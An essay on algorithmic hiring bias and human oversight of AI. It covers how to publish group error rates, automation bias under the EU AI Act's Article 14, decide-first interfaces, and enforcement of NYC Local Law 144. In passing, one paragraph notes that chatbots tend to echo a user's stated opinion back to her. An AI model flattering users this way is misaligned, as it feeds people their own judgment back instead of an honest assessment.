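Participants in the training-data experiments relied on performance once they saw it. "Bias in performance is very, very persuasive," Chen told Penn State. That suggests publishing performance results, so that people don't have to work out what the training data implies.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants in each group could do the job. The biased program passes 60 people from group A, of whom 48 could do it, and 30 from group B, of whom 24 could. Its record could include either of these figures:

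| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants whom the program rejects | 20% | 60% |
| People the program passes who turn out to be capable | 80% | 80% |

The first row makes the bias obvious, and the second makes the program look perfectly fair. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over a similar choice of measure, but here the groups are equally capable, so a difference in ability can't justify the gap in the first row. A vendor that could choose which row to publish would have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

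The second row is also easier to calculate. An employer can find out how the people it hired are performing, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. To estimate the first row, it would have to hire some people whom the program rejected, or find another measure of ability for everyone. A disclosure law therefore has to specify which figure employers must report, and may have to require only pass rates, which can be calculated without information about performance. Pass rates would immediately show the ratio of 0.5, but readers couldn't tell from them whether the requirements of the job justified it.

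No experiment seems to have shown users a system's published error rates by group and then measured whether they checked its output more. The closest is the loan experiment by Mok and colleagues, in which many participants noticed the bias against women. But those participants watched ten cases one at a time, and people who read two percentages on a website may react differently.

In the Berkeley study of bail and loan decisions, people who saw performance statistics tended to choose the more efficient decision-maker, so some users may still use a system after reading that it is less accurate for a group other than their own. Published accuracy rates might have more effect on journalists, regulators and lawyers, because a few interested readers among them are enough to start an investigation or a lawsuit.

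### Requiring a human reviewer

The EU's rule on human oversight is more demanding than its rule on notices. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, an unusual case of a psychological finding being written into law.

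Many governments had already required human review without much evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies depended on people being able to do this, while the evidence suggested that people couldn't.

Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a policy brief, citing an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. He argued that an organisation should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that case. He also criticised the AI Act for ignoring human error, although the Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned automation bias.

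Reviewers are sometimes less deferential, at least when they have their own evidence that the machine is wrong. The Dutch civil servants had such evidence, while participants in the University of Washington hiring experiment had very little.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't supply this evidence. A reviewer can believe that people trust computers too much and still not know which of the 30 recommendations on her screen is wrong. Awareness also doesn't always reduce overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a short lesson on AI did not make people rely less on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

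Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The company that builds a screening program can add an on-screen warning and explain the program's scores, but it can't stop an employer from giving recruiters less than a minute for each CV, as the University of Washington participants had.

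Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the awareness requirement will be easy to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but not what a recruiter was thinking when she clicked "accept". A more practical test would be to insert some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. That would also satisfy Walter's condition, because the employer would learn whether its reviewers prevent any harm.

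For AI that identifies people remotely, such as from video footage, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed half of the false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only a quarter of them. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved the match, or both trust the software, they could confirm nearly half. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where a second check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas.

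### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may look only for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to make her decide before she sees it. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a problem when they might otherwise just accept an answer.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. In one design, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the AI's answer only if they requested it, and in a third, they had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI significantly more than simply explaining its recommendations did. But people tended to like and trust the designs less when they performed better with them, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings might reject the most effective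 one.

The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy effortful thinking. An employer that makes all its recruiters decide first may therefore see the least improvement from those who most dislike checking.

People who decide before seeing the machine's answer can still be influenced by it. Participants in the weight-of-advice experiments always gave their own answer first, then moved up to halfway towards the algorithm's, though this was usually sensible.

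In hiring, recruiters' initial decisions would be useful even if they later changed their minds. An employer that recorded their choices before and after each recommendation could compare the totals to see whether the program was moving recruiters towards one group, as the biased AI did in the University of Washington experiment. This would work even if no one detected bias in any single case.

Deciding first takes a recruiter almost 17 hours if she spends five minutes on each of 200 applications, which removes most of the reason for buying a screening program. She could instead decide first on a random 20, which would take under two hours. That sample would reveal a large bias but could easily miss a small one.

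Another difficulty is that chatbots tend to agree with what the user has already said. If someone tells a chatbot she thinks her sister was in the wrong and asks its opinion, she may only get her own judgment back. She would do better to write down her judgment first, ask without revealing it, and then compare the chatbot's answer with her own. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment came before today's chatbots, and its AI didn't adjust its suggestions to suit the user.

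### Yearly audits in New York City

Even when recruiters decide first, someone has to think to add up their decisions. A yearly audit adds up the results on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

New York City has required such audits of hiring software since 2023. N'dure, in *NYC Local Law 144*, sets out an employer's main duties:

1. It must commission an independent bias audit of the software every year.
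2. It must post a summary of the results on its website.
3. It must tell candidates at least ten business days before it uses the software to evaluate them.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. It would therefore reveal the screening program's ratio of 0.5 if A and B were racial groups, whether or not any recruiter or applicant had noticed a problem. The law doesn't set a ratio that software has to reach, so an employer could publish the 0.5 and keep using the program. But publishing it would give rejected applicants useful evidence for a lawsuit under other laws, and that risk may be a stronger incentive than the city's fines, which start at $500.

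All this depends on employers obeying the law, and the city has been poor at checking. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The violations are only potential, and one company could account for several, so the figures don't show how many companies broke the law. But even if only a third of the auditors' findings were correct, the city would have missed most of the violations.

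The gap results partly from how the city looked for violations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement among the problems. A system based on complaints works badly here because applicants won't know they have grounds to complain if an employer uses screening software without giving the required notice. The city also had particular trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

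The law requires bias audits even when no one suspects bias, but the city relies on complaints to find employers that break the law. A compulsory register of employers that use software covered by the law would help, because the city could compare it with the audits they had posted. Employers could still fail to register, but the city could also ask vendors for their customers' names. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and more regular inspections would also reduce its reliance on complaints.

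Another gap is that the law's definition of hiring software covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human discretion. An employer can argue that its software is exempt because recruiters make the final decisions and treat the score as one factor among many. This is a poor exemption because even participants in the hiring experiment who said the AI's recommendations weren't important to them could be swayed by its bias.

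### Warnings that favour a less fair human

Disclosure rules for AI usually don't apply to the people it might replace. Suppose that all applicants are equally qualified, and that managers choosing by hand pass 60 from group A and 24 from group B, a ratio of 0.4. A program passes 60 and 42, a ratio of 0.7. The program is biased, but much less than the managers are. If the law makes the employer publish only the program's ratio, applicants from group B may ask for a human to decide instead, which would lower their chances of passing.

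People can turn away from good AI work when they learn where it came from. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which participants preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but liked them less once they did. It also cites a study in which AI-generated ads got higher ratings than human ones, and disclosure reduced their lead.

A label can also reduce how much people learn. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, those who knew from the start that AI had created a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less information. The messages were of professional quality, and people who weren't told about the AI didn't suspect it. This is a substantial drawback for a health agency with sound advice to give.

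Concealing the use of AI can also reduce trust. When participants learned about the AI only afterwards, they thought the source less trustworthy and less transparent. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else exposed a person's use of AI. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that the threat of exposure could motivate people to follow a mandatory disclosure policy if an organisation enforces it strictly. An agency that hides its use of AI may therefore keep its readers' attention for a while but lose more of their trust later.

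None of these experiments offered people a choice between an AI and a less fair human, so they don't show how often warnings lead to more discrimination. The hiring survey suggests the risk is real, since some Americans were unwilling to apply to an employer that used AI even though they expected AI to treat applicants more alike than people do. But applicants who need a job may apply anyway, and patients or defendants often have no say in whether someone uses AI in their case.

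Rules that cover only software could influence whether employers use it for hiring. A company that must audit its hiring software and publish the results, but doesn't have to do the same for its interviews, can avoid the work and the embarrassment by going back to interviews. The four-fifths guidelines don't create this incentive because they apply to any selection procedure, whether a person or a program carries it out.

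The simplest remedy would be to publish the same figures for the managers and the program. An applicant from group B who sees a ratio of 0.4 for the managers and 0.7 for the program has good reason to prefer the program and to ask why its ratio isn't closer to 1.
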